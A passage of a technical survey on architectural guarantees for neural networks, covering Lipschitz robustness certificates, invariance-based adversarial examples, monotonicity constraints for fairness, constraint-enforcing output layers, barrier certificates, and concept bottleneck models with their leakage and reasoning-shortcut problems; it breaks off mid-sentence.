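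The two classifiers make the same mistakes and have the same accuracy, adversarial examples and certified radii. Furuya and colleagues cite this argument to justify concentrating on 1-Lipschitz transformers. It does not apply to standard attention on unbounded inputs, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. It also does not apply when the output is itself the answer, as in predicting a price, because a 1-Lipschitz network cannot come close to y = 5x.

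Requiring L = 1 therefore doesn't rule out any set of classification decisions, however absurd, but it does limit the margins. If two inputs a distance d apart get different answers, their certified radii can add up to at most d, because otherwise some point between them would have to get both answers.

Béthune and colleagues also prove directly that a 1-Lipschitz function can separate any two classes that do not touch. A simple construction shows why. Let d₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of the positive class, and d₋(x) the distance to the nearest member of the negative one. Moving x by δ changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖, so

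f(x) = (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / 2

is 1-Lipschitz. For a member of the positive class, d₊ is zero and f is positive, and for a member of the negative class f is negative. The border between the classes may be as tangled as one likes. In one experiment, a 1-Lipschitz network learned a border shaped like a Koch snowflake, a curve covered in smaller and smaller spikes.

If the classes are at least ε apart, f is at least ε/2 away from zero on all their members, so a 1-Lipschitz network that stays within less than ε/2 of f on them makes no errors. To show that such a network exists, Béthune and colleagues rely on a theorem by Anil and colleagues. The theorem does not cover networks with orthogonal matrices, which Béthune and colleagues used in their experiments, though they had not found a function that those networks failed to approximate.

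They then repeated the random-label experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using a network guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz, with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Trained with a loss that rewards large margins, the network fitted 99.8% of the random labels. It also had a certified radius of at least 36/255 around 91% of the training images, and of at least 72/255 around 19%. Its accuracy on validation images was 1%, the same as guessing.

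These certificates are valid even though the answers they certify were randomly generated. A certified radius can be as large as half the distance to the nearest training image with a different label, whether or not the labels are correct.

Margins do carry some information about accuracy when there are enough training examples. Béthune and colleagues prove that if a 1-Lipschitz classifier's answer counts only when its margin exceeds a fixed m, such classifiers can fit only a limited number of examples with arbitrary labels. With far more examples than that limit, doing well in training is good evidence that a classifier will do well on new data. But the limit grows in proportion to (1/m)ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. A CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs, so halving the margin multiplies the limit by 2³⁰⁷². The 50,000 training photographs are far too few to provide that evidence, so the random-label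 result does not contradict the theorem.

The data and the loss therefore determine which function a 1-Lipschitz network learns. Béthune and colleagues multiplied the network's scores by a constant before computing the loss, and tested different values of that constant. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, a value of 8 gave 62.8% accuracy and 2.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. With a value of 0.25, the same architecture had 40.6% accuracy and 29.7% certified accuracy.

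### Changes that people notice and the classifier ignores

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer when the answer should stay the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs that cause the opposite error, in which the network keeps an answer that should change.

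To find them, they built a network that can also run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of these as class scores and ignores the rest. A small example is a network that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) and uses only the sum as its score. The input (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and (0, 5) becomes (5, −5). Combining the 4 from the first output with the −5 from the second gives (4, −5), which the network run backwards turns into (−0.5, 4.5). This input is close to (0, 5) but has exactly the same score as (3, 1).

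With photographs, the resulting image looked like the second picture but had all 1,000 class scores of the first. The network's accuracy on ImageNet was about 70%, close to that of several standard networks of its time. A numerical search found similar images for a standard 152-layer network. However, these changes replace most of the picture, so they do not affect certificates, which cover only small changes.

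Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such errors within the radius at which a classifier is stable. The extreme case is a classifier that outputs "3" for every input. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so no disturbance can change its output. A less extreme classifier uses a threshold of 0.5 to turn every pixel black or white before classifying a handwritten digit. Since most pixels in such images are near 0 or 1, even a change of 0.4 to every pixel usually makes no difference. But the threshold also erases a stroke drawn with the value 0.49, which a person can plainly see.

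A year later, the same researchers published a fuller study, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because it was the only data set on which classifiers could resist large changes. For each digit, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. The program made 100 altered digits for each kind of limit on the changes. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

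Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label:

| Permitted change | Made by | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| A few pixels by any amount (26 of 784 on average, when successful) | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
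| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Another group had published a classifier with a proof that it labels at least 87% of the test digits correctly and keeps those labels under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof came from verifying the trained weights, not from the architecture, but a Lipschitz certificate for the same changes would give the same guarantee. On the program's 100 digits with changes of up to 0.4, this classifier gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the people on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the digits altered by hand. These are exactly the shares of digits to which people had not given a new label, so the classifier was evidently wrong on the digits that people had relabeled.

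A classifier without any defense did better, agreeing with people on 33% of the digits they had relabeled after changes of up to 0.3. A classifier adversarially trained for that limit agreed with them on none. These percentages come from few images, but when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of classifiers against larger and larger disturbances, agreement with people fell across the series.

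Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are clean and centered. Among such digits, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect that number. A classifier can rely on clues like this and still score well. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained against large disturbances still agreed less often than the undefended one.

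Tramèr and colleagues argue that any simple measure of distance forces a choice between the two kinds of error. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise that changes the image by the same distance is imperceptible. A classifier that is stable at distance 19 must therefore label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one that is stable only at shorter distances may change its answer because of the noise.

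A distance that matched human judgment would avoid the choice, but constructing one is as hard as the original task. Under such a distance, every image with the same label as x would be closer to x than any image with a different label. One could then classify every image perfectly by taking one labeled example per class and finding the nearest.

Current certificates for photographs are probably too small for this to matter often. LipNeXt's largest radius on ImageNet is 1, far below 19. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255 per pixel value could turn one class into another. Changing every value by that much gives a Euclidean distance of about 7, while LipNeXt's largest radius is 0.42. Images of very small objects may be an exception, since a small change can cover the object. The conflict will become more common as certified radii grow, so a larger radius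 is not always an improvement.

### Stable and correct

Researchers who certify networks can reply that they claim only stability. Brau and colleagues write in their tutorial that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer for every image in the neighborhood. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the network makes its prediction, and Brau and colleagues know of no approach that comes close.

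This reply is enough for the random labels and the rescaling argument, which show only that stable answers can be wrong, but it is less complete for the altered digits. Certified accuracy is measured against labels from the people who compiled the test set, who looked only at the original images. The digit classifier's 87% figure is correct by this measure.

The 13% figure is an upper limit on the share of wrong answers an attacker can cause only if no change within the radius alters the true label. The digits altered by hand show that this assumption is often false at 0.4 per pixel. No calculation on the network can check it, because it concerns what people see in the images.

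A program can compute the certified radius for a new photograph, but it has no label to check the network's answer against. The network that Béthune and colleagues trained on random labels would also return a radius, but its answer would be correct about one time in a hundred.

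## Guarantees about quantities that already have a meaning

A pixel means almost nothing on its own, so it is hard to turn a guarantee about pixels into one about the objects in a picture. In a bank's records, however, one column contains the applicant's income and another the number of months since the last payment. A guarantee that a credit model is monotone in income therefore looks like a guarantee about meaning.

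### Fairness rules as monotonicity

*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) proposes building ethical rules into models as monotonicity constraints. (Deontological ethics judges an act by the rules it follows, not by its results.) One kind of rule forbids a model to penalize people for a better record. Another favors the less fortunate when everything else is equal. The paper's examples include fines that never fall as the speeding gets worse, and transplant scores that never fall as the patient gets sicker.

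A network trained in the ordinary way can easily break these rules. Wang and Gupta trained a small neural network to predict which law students would pass the bar exam from their college grade average and their score on the law school admission test. Among students with a test score of 15, the network gave those with a grade average of 2.7 a higher chance of passing than those with 3.5. It had 19,064 training examples, but some combinations of grade average and test score were rare, and the network had probably fitted noise in those cases.

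They then used a simpler model, which computes a separate curve for each input and adds the results. Requiring both curves to rise made the model monotone and hardly changed its test accuracy (94.97%, compared with 94.89% without the requirement).

In a dataset of 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan, an unconstrained model predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind on their bills than for people two or three months behind. Only 122 people in the training set were three or more months behind. Constraining this input solved the problem without reducing accuracy. In a larger model with 24 inputs, six of them constrained, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance because training accuracy was almost the same. But the drop means about 70 more wrong predictions in a test set of 6,000 people, which seems a lot for chance.

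Other researchers have used monotonicity in models of credit ratings and house prices. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses it in models of prostate cancer to correct predictions that conflict with clinicians' experience.

### What such a rule leaves open

A monotonicity rule constrains the scores of two applicants who differ in one respect. It does not determine how much a better grade raises the score or what score is high enough for admission. A model that gives every applicant the same score satisfies the rule.

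Real applicants usually differ in several respects at once. Suppose that in state A a model funds 80% of requests from poorer schools and 70% from richer ones, and that in state B it funds 30% and 20%. Poorer schools do better in both states. But if 90% of the requests from richer schools come from A and 90% of those from poorer schools come from B, the model funds 0.9 · 70 + 0.1 · 20 = 65% of the requests from richer schools but only 0.1 · 80 + 0.9 · 30 = 35% of those from poorer ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

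Wang and Gupta prove that monotonicity limits this effect. The richer schools' average is at most C times the poorer schools' average, where C is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares at any value of the other inputs. In the example, C is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the limit is 315%, which is no restriction. But in an experiment with 619,327 requests from teachers to donors, the constraints reduced the largest gap in favor of richer schools from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, and the model ranked projects as well as it did without them.

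A model can also penalize poverty indirectly, through an unconstrained input that correlates with it. The method does not apply directly to addresses, photographs or voice recordings, because they have no natural order.

Even a well-chosen column may not measure the quantity the rule is about. Wang and Gupta point out that grading standards differ between universities, and imagine one that gives every student a 2.7. A student with a 3.5 from a lenient college might be less able than a student with a 2.7 from this university, but if their test scores were equal, a monotone model could never rank the student with the 3.5 lower.

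### Output layers that enforce constraints exactly

A final layer can enforce requirements on the output for a single input, such as a limit on the power a plant may produce.

Suppose the output y must satisfy a·y ≤ b, where a and b may depend on the input x. Control engineers were already using a layer that returns the nearest permitted point:

P(y) = y − (a/‖a‖²) ReLU(a·y − b).

If y satisfies the requirement, the ReLU is zero and y stays the same. Otherwise the layer moves y to the boundary. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example in which the first output must be at least x times the second, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. If the network produces y = (3, 5) at x = 1, then a·y = −3 + 5 = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4).

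If these outputs were a day's highest and average temperatures, the layer would guarantee that the highest is never below the average. On a day when the true values were 12 and 8, the corrected forecast would satisfy this constraint but still be wrong.

HardNet extends the formula to several constraints, b₁ ≤ Ay ≤ b₂, where A is a matrix with one row for each constraint:

P(y) = y + A⁺[ReLU(b₁ − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − b₂)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

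The proof is short. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying P(y) by A gives

AP(y) = Ay + ReLU(b₁ − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − b₂).

Each entry of Ay below its lower limit rises exactly to that limit, each entry above its upper limit falls to that limit, and the others stay the same. This works for any y, and therefore for any weights. It requires that, for every x, some output satisfies all the constraints. The rows of A must also be linearly independent, so A can have no more rows than y has entries.

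Min and Azizan also prove that the layer does not make the network less expressive. This result further assumes that the inputs come from a closed and bounded region and that A changes continuously with x. If the network without the layer can approximate every function in some class, then with the layer it can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. The correction increases the distance to such a function by at most a bounded factor, so a network that was close enough beforehand is still close afterwards.

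In a small test with 50 training points between −1.2 and 1.2, the mean squared error on test points between −2 and 2 was 0.16 with HardNet, 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 with a soft penalty. The penalty applied only at the training points, and constraint violations elsewhere were slightly larger than without it.

In another experiment, networks steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles:

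| Controller | Cost of the route | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional safe controller | 948 | 0 |
| Ordinary network | 422 | 157.6 |
| Network with a soft penalty | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 |

To obtain constraints that HardNet can enforce, Min and Azizan defined a function for each obstacle that is positive when the vehicle is at a safe distance, and limited how fast the function may decrease. For this vehicle, the limit is affine in the steering command. Calculating the limit requires knowing exactly how the vehicle responds to commands.

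### Redundant constraints and divided safe sets

HardNet's condition on the rows of A rules out some simple cases. Suppose a single output must satisfy both y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2, and the network proposes 3. AAᵀ then has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, averages the two corrections of 2 and 1. This gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which violates y ≤ 1. A designer could delete y ≤ 2 here, but if the limits depend on the input, which one is redundant may change too.

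CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, removes this condition and allows any number of constraints. If the proposed output violates a constraint, the layer takes each set of constraints no larger than the number of outputs, treats the constraints in it as equations, and finds a point that solves them. It discards the points that violate a constraint and returns the remaining point nearest to the proposed output. In the example, the candidates are 1 and 2, and the layer discards 2.

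At least one candidate always remains. In two dimensions, for instance, if the permitted region has a corner, solving the equations of two constraints gives that corner. If the equations have more than one solution, as along an edge, a second trained network influences which point the layer picks. Zhao and colleagues prove the same kind of approximation result as for HardNet, provided the permitted region is never empty, the constraints change continuously with the input, and the inputs come from a closed and bounded region. The drawback is that the number of sets can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m constraints, or 1,023 for ten.

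Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, avoid this search by mixing the outputs of two networks, one trained for accuracy and a safe one whose output is always permitted. For example, if the limit is 4 and the accurate network outputs 7 while the safe one outputs 1, averaging the two gives exactly 4. The combination can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints if the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, the accurate network is a universal approximator, and the safe network's possible outputs and their mixtures come arbitrarily close to every permitted output. In practice, they restrict the safe network to linear functions of the input, which they can compute in advance.

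All these linear constraints describe convex regions, which contain the midpoint between any two permitted outputs. This is a problem for a car that can safely swerve left or right around an obstacle but cannot go straight. ShardNet can handle such divided safe sets because its classifier first chooses one piece of the set. Chung and Kousik tested it on a simple moving object whose acceleration the network controls. The object never left the verified safe set, and the training objective was about a third of the value for an earlier method that repairs unsafe controllers. Chung and Kousik can also train a network to describe the safe set, but the guarantee then depends on verifying that network after training.

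### A network that is easy to verify

Some requirements are too complicated for a correction formula. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) introduces an architecture that makes such requirements easier to verify.

One method divides the network into a large part, which turns the input into a vector z, and an affine last layer. It clips each entry of z to an interval whose limits come from two much simpler models before passing the vector to the last layer. The clipped vector therefore lies in a known box, whatever the large part computes. If no point in the box leads to a forbidden output, the whole network meets the requirement, and the verifier can ignore the large part. This check takes polynomial time when the limits are linear functions of the input and linear inequalities define both the inputs covered and the outputs permitted.

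Suppose the box allows z₁ between 0 and 2 and z₂ between 0 and 1, and the last layer computes 3z₁ − z₂ + 1. The largest output over the box is 7, at (2, 0), so the output never exceeds 8. This does not show whether the output can exceed 6, because the large part might never produce (2, 0). Francobaldi and Lombardi still treat (2, 0) as a counterexample and make the smallest change to the last layer that removes it. Here, the coefficient 3 becomes 2.6 and the constant 1 becomes 0.8, so the output at (2, 0) is exactly 6.

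The box holds for all weights, but the requirement holds only if the final round of corrections succeeds within a set number of steps. The resulting networks were slightly less accurate than networks whose predictions were corrected afterwards by a separate program, but they needed no correction in use. Francobaldi and Lombardi leave rounding errors to future work.

### Barrier certificates for monotone systems

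A controller's individual commands may all satisfy their limits while the machine drifts toward danger. A barrier certificate is a function that proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. Let F(x, u) be the state that follows x under a disturbance u. A function B is a barrier certificate if there are numbers γ ≤ δ < η such that

- B(x) ≤ γ for every initial state x,
- B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state x,
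- whenever B(x) ≤ δ, also B(F(x, u)) ≤ δ for every possible u.

B starts at or below δ, and each step keeps it there, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state.

Each minute, half the cars in a line at a junction leave and up to 10 arrive, so a line of x cars becomes x/2 + u, where u is the number of arrivals. The line starts with at most 10 cars, and 30 or more would block the next junction. B(x) = x is a barrier certificate with γ = 10, δ = 25 and η = 30, because a line of at most 25 cars has at most 12.5 + 10 = 22.5 a minute later.

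Finding and checking a certificate is much harder with thousands of junctions, because dividing the range of each of n coordinates in half gives 2ⁿ boxes. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* simplifies the problem with two assumptions. The first is that the system is monotone, meaning that raising any coordinate of the state or the disturbance never lowers any coordinate of the next state. The second is that the unsafe set is upper-closed, meaning that raising any coordinate of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. The second assumption holds for crowded roads and excessive drug concentrations, but not for blood sugar, which can also be too low.

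Under these assumptions, the system is safe if and only if it has a monotone barrier certificate. Any certificate proves safety. For the converse, suppose the system is safe, and let B be 0 at every state that is less than or equal to a single reachable state in every coordinate, and 1 elsewhere.

B is monotone because lowering a coordinate never leads out of the collection. A step of the system never leads out of it either, because if x is no higher than a reachable state y, then the state after x is no higher than the state after y, which is also reachable. The collection contains no unsafe state, because otherwise some reachable state would be at least as high in every coordinate and therefore also unsafe.

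Monotonicity also reduces the number of checks. In any box, a monotone B is lowest at the bottom corner, where all coordinates are smallest, and highest at the top corner, where they are all largest. For a box of initial states, it is enough to check that B ≤ γ at the top corner, and for a box of unsafe states, that B ≥ η at the bottom corner. For the third condition, if B ≤ δ at the bottom corner, the program simulates one step from the top corner with the largest disturbance and checks that B is still at most δ. If the boxes for the line of cars are 0–10, 10–20, 20–30 and 30–40, the program simulates a step from 10, 20 and 30 cars and gets 15, 20 and 25, none of them above δ. The last box needs no simulation because B is above δ at its bottom corner. The program needs a simulator of the system but not its equations.

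The paper finds B by training a Max-Monotone Network, a variant of Sill's min-max network. The variant adds a branch that takes the largest coordinate of x, and it passes each branch's maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum. The network is monotone for all weights and can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded partial derivatives on the unit cube.

Whether the network is a barrier certificate depends on training. The loss measures how far the network is from passing all the checks, and only a loss of exactly zero proves that it is a certificate. If training doesn't reach zero loss, the program divides the boxes more finely and tries again, but it may still fail.

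The largest test was a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, connected like the nodes of a power-grid test case. The program had to find a controller and a certificate for keeping every oscillator's angle within 22.5 degrees. This took 13,666 simulator queries and 787 seconds on average, using a version of the third condition that covers two steps at a time. One competing method had not finished after 12 hours, and another, whose number of samples grows like 2ⁿ, ran out of memory.

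This test may be easier than its size suggests because, in all the large tests, a state is unsafe when any coordinate exceeds a common limit, and the branch with the largest coordinate can detect exactly that. The number of queries grows in proportion to n only if the number of boxes does not depend on n. A traffic problem with two coordinates needed 103,000 boxes when the program looked only one step ahead.

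### Where the meaning comes from

In all these cases, people decided what each number meant before training began. The Taiwanese records count how many months late a payment is, with negative numbers for early payments. If a lender's file used the opposite sign, the same architecture would guarantee, by an equally valid proof, that paying earlier never lowers an applicant's predicted risk.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the numbers it applies to. A barrier certificate based on a simulator proves only that the simulated system is safe, and HardNet's vehicle avoids obstacles only at the positions it receives. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* notes that most controllers with such certificates are designed as if the true state were known, but in practice it has to be inferred from measurements. The paper therefore trains a network to estimate the state,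 and adapts HardNet's layer to limit how much measurement errors can disturb the estimate. This limit holds for a learned model of the system, so how well it applies to the real system depends on how accurate that model is.

Some controllers can tolerate errors up to a known limit. If a controller keeps the estimated distance to an obstacle above 2 meters, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.5 meters, the true distance stays above 1.5 meters. But the 0.5-meter limit has to come from evidence about the sensor and the vehicle, because the controller's architecture cannot supply it.

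## Guarantees about concepts that the network learns

Photographs and texts don't have labeled columns as a bank's records do, so a network that should follow rules about pedestrians or toxic language must first learn to recognize them. Since 2020, researchers have designed architectures that give each learned concept a fixed place inside the network and constrain what the network does with it.

### Concept bottleneck models

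*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) divides a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns an image x into a short list of scores, one for each concept that experts have named. The second part, f, computes the answer from these scores alone, so the whole network is f(g(x)). One test used 36,369 knee x-rays and ten concepts, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. The other used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 concepts such as wing color. Similar models existed by 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy.

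The architecture guarantees that images with the same scores get the same answer:

g(x) = g(x′) implies f(g(x)) = f(g(x′)).

This holds for all weights, because f has no other input. For the same reason, a doctor who disagrees with the score for bone spurs can change it and have f recompute the answer.

However, the architecture does not make that score respond to bone spurs. With random weights, the score is an arbitrary function of the pixels. The network learns the connection by training on images whose concepts people have labeled, with a loss that penalizes wrong scores. (According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained on captioned images have since made it unnecessary to label the concepts in every image.) Koh and colleagues therefore had to measure whether the scores matched the concepts they were named after. About 3% of the concept predictions on new bird photographs were wrong.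 They caution that a network can pass such a test by relying on a misleading cue if the test images also contain that cue.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways of training a network made of two parts: g, which scores the concepts, and f, which predicts the final answer from those scores. Independent training fits f to the true concepts, sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's scores, and joint training fits both parts at once. On bird classification, joint training had the lowest error rate of the three, at 19.9% compared with 24.0% for independent training, though an ordinary network reached 17.5%. But joint training lets the final answers influence what the scores contain.

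### Leakage

A score is a real number, so it can carry more information than whether a concept is present. Suppose that 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 all count as "bone spurs present", and that the last digit encodes the severity of the arthritis. The score would do very well in a test of concept accuracy, yet f's output could depend only on the severity and not on whether bone spurs are present. Researchers call such extra information leakage.

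Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained networks on the x-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. A predictor that received only the true value of that concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained bottlenecks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so their single score must have contained much more information than the concept. Independent and sequential bottlenecks had errors close to those of the predictor that received the true value.

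But training g separately does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained g to predict the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits, after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no". They then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using g's two scores. With the correct values, f could only have guessed, with 50% accuracy, but with g's scores it was right 69% of the time. The scores still varied from image to image, roughly following the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

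In another experiment, the label was positive when at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck had scores for only two. Mahinpei and colleagues measured the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The two known concepts are both true in half of the positive examples, and only one is true in the rest. In half of the negative examples one of them is true, and in the rest neither is. If examples are ranked by how many of the known concepts are true, the positive example ranks higher in three of the four equally likely pairings and ties in the fourth, which gives 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have contained nearly all the relevant information about the third concept.

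Giving the network a third, unnamed score did not solve the problem, because that score did not reliably represent the missing concept. Training the scores to be uncorrelated did not solve it either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated even when one determines the other. For example, x and x² are uncorrelated when x is −1, 0 and 1 equally often.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 limits leakage by construction. With k rounded scores, f has only 2ᵏ possible inputs, so a bottleneck with one concept can give at most two answers, whatever the weights. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to about 50% on data where the concepts were unrelated to the answer, as expected without leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats separately trained bottlenecks with rounded scores as free of leakage by definition.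 Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because a modest number of rounded scores for random, meaningless concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. With the 112 bird concepts, f has 2¹¹² possible inputs, which is no restriction in practice.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A network with 500 additional unnamed scores reached 73.3%. In the larger network, two birds with identical scores for the named concepts can get different answers, so the original guarantee no longer applies to those concepts.

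Espinosa Zarlenga instead tries to keep the network correctable. An extra term in the loss penalizes wrong answers when the concept scores are replaced with their true values. With this term, correcting concepts improved the accuracy of the larger network. On average, 4.3 of its five most influential scores for a species were also among the top five in the independently trained bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the extra term. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that this happens because networks tend to learn simple solutions. The extra term is a soft penalty, so it does not guarantee that corrections will improve accuracy.

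### Bottlenecks in language models

No practical list of concepts covers everything a text might need. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, therefore added an unnamed layer beside the named concepts when they converted Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, into a concept bottleneck model. The output could then depend on the unnamed layer alone. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed layer, and trained that layer to make the classifier fail.

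They tested the result by setting one concept's score high and the others to zero, then having another model classify the generated text. The text matched the chosen concept in 76 to 95% of cases, depending on the data set, compared with 21 to 69% without the extra training. They also built a chatbot with scores for harmful requests and for benign and toxic replies. It detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy in their test, but setting the reply scores by hand produced the intended kind of reply 91% of the time.

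Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) is a company's announcement of a language model trained with a concept bottleneck from the start. Like other language models, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. In Steerling-8B the logit of a token y is a sum,

ℓ(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is a remainder. Suppose the token "goal" has a logit of 5, with 3 from "sports", 1 from "celebration" and 1 from the remainder. Removing "sports" then lowers the logit to exactly 2. This arithmetic is correct for any weights.

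Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a model with more than 33,000 named concepts, unnamed concepts that it develops during training, and the remainder. This is a weaker guarantee than the claim in Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The technical report also acknowledges that the number labeled "sports" might contain hidden information about gender. The label would then be incomplete, although the number's contribution to the logit would still be exact.

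### Rules that hold for the wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic networks replace f with a logical rule. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network looks at the camera image and estimates the probability p of a pedestrian and the probability r of a red light. A layer without any weights then computes

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

For p = 0.9 and r = 0.2, the result is 0.92. The layer adds the probabilities of all combinations for which the rule requires stopping, so "pedestrian, but keep driving" has zero probability whatever the weights are.

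This guarantee covers the concepts and the answer together, so rounding each probability separately can produce inconsistent results. If p and r are both 0.4, P(stop) is 0.64, and a program that rounded each number would report no pedestrian, no red light and a decision to stop.

The training data often record only whether the car should have stopped. For an image with a pedestrian and a green light, the correct values, p = 1 and r = 0, and the swapped values, p = 0 and r = 1, both give the right answer with certainty. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies such reasoning shortcuts, in which a network achieves high accuracy with concepts that have unintended meanings. The confusion may be harmless until someone uses the concepts in another rule, such as one that lets an ambulance pass a red light when there is no pedestrian. A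 network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then send the ambulance toward them.

To state the condition formally, let c be the true combination of concepts in a scene, β(c) the answer that the rule gives, and α(c) the combination that the network reports. Assume for simplicity that this report depends only on c. The network gets every training label right if

β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the training data,

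and it has learned a shortcut if, in addition, α(c) ≠ c for at least one c. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) likewise characterizes shortcuts as unintended remappings of the concepts that are optimal for the training objective.

For pedestrians and red lights there are four combinations. The network must report "neither" correctly, because it is the only combination that allows driving on. It can report each of the other three as any of those three, so 3³ = 27 mappings fit the labels perfectly, and only one of them is right. The same counting shows how much each of several remedies would help:

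| Training information | Mappings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Whether to stop | 27 |
| The same, plus concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian | 9 |
| The same as the first row, plus a requirement that the concepts distinguish all four kinds of scene | 6 |
| The same as the first row, plus the ambulance's correct decisions | 4 |
| Concept labels for all kinds of scene | 1 |

In the third row, the network is trained to reconstruct the image from its concepts. This prevents it from giving two kinds of scene the same concepts, but not from swapping their concepts, since a swap loses no information. The ambulance's decisions depend only on pedestrians, so training on them prevents the network from confusing a pedestrian with a red light, but it could still report a red light beside every pedestrian. Labeling every concept works in this small example, but it takes a lot of work, and avoiding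 that work was one reason to use a rule. A real network's reports can also depend on the background or the weather, which allows many more mappings.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of reconstruction and concept labels, and Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are difficult to deal with. Marconato and others proposed another approach in 2024. They accept that shortcuts may remain and try to make the network uncertain about concepts that the data do not determine.

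*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light", for example, leaves the stopping rule unchanged. In the paper's example, a network has to learn from addition problems which of its outputs stands for which digit, and swapping 1 and 2 violates none of the constraints. The equation 1 + 2 = 3 remains true after the swap. An equation such as 1 + 1 = 2 would rule out the swap, because it would become 2 + 2 = 1. A designer can therefore look for some shortcuts by examining the rules before training.

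### A monotone language model

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, apply monotonicity inside a transformer. They start from the idea that adding evidence should not weaken a conclusion, and that adding a safety instruction should not make a model more permissive.

Cooper and colleagues first choose several directions in the space of internal vectors, which they call semantic axes, and make them the rows of a matrix A. For an internal vector h, the list Ah then gives its position along each axis. They replace every feed-forward layer (the small network that follows attention) with

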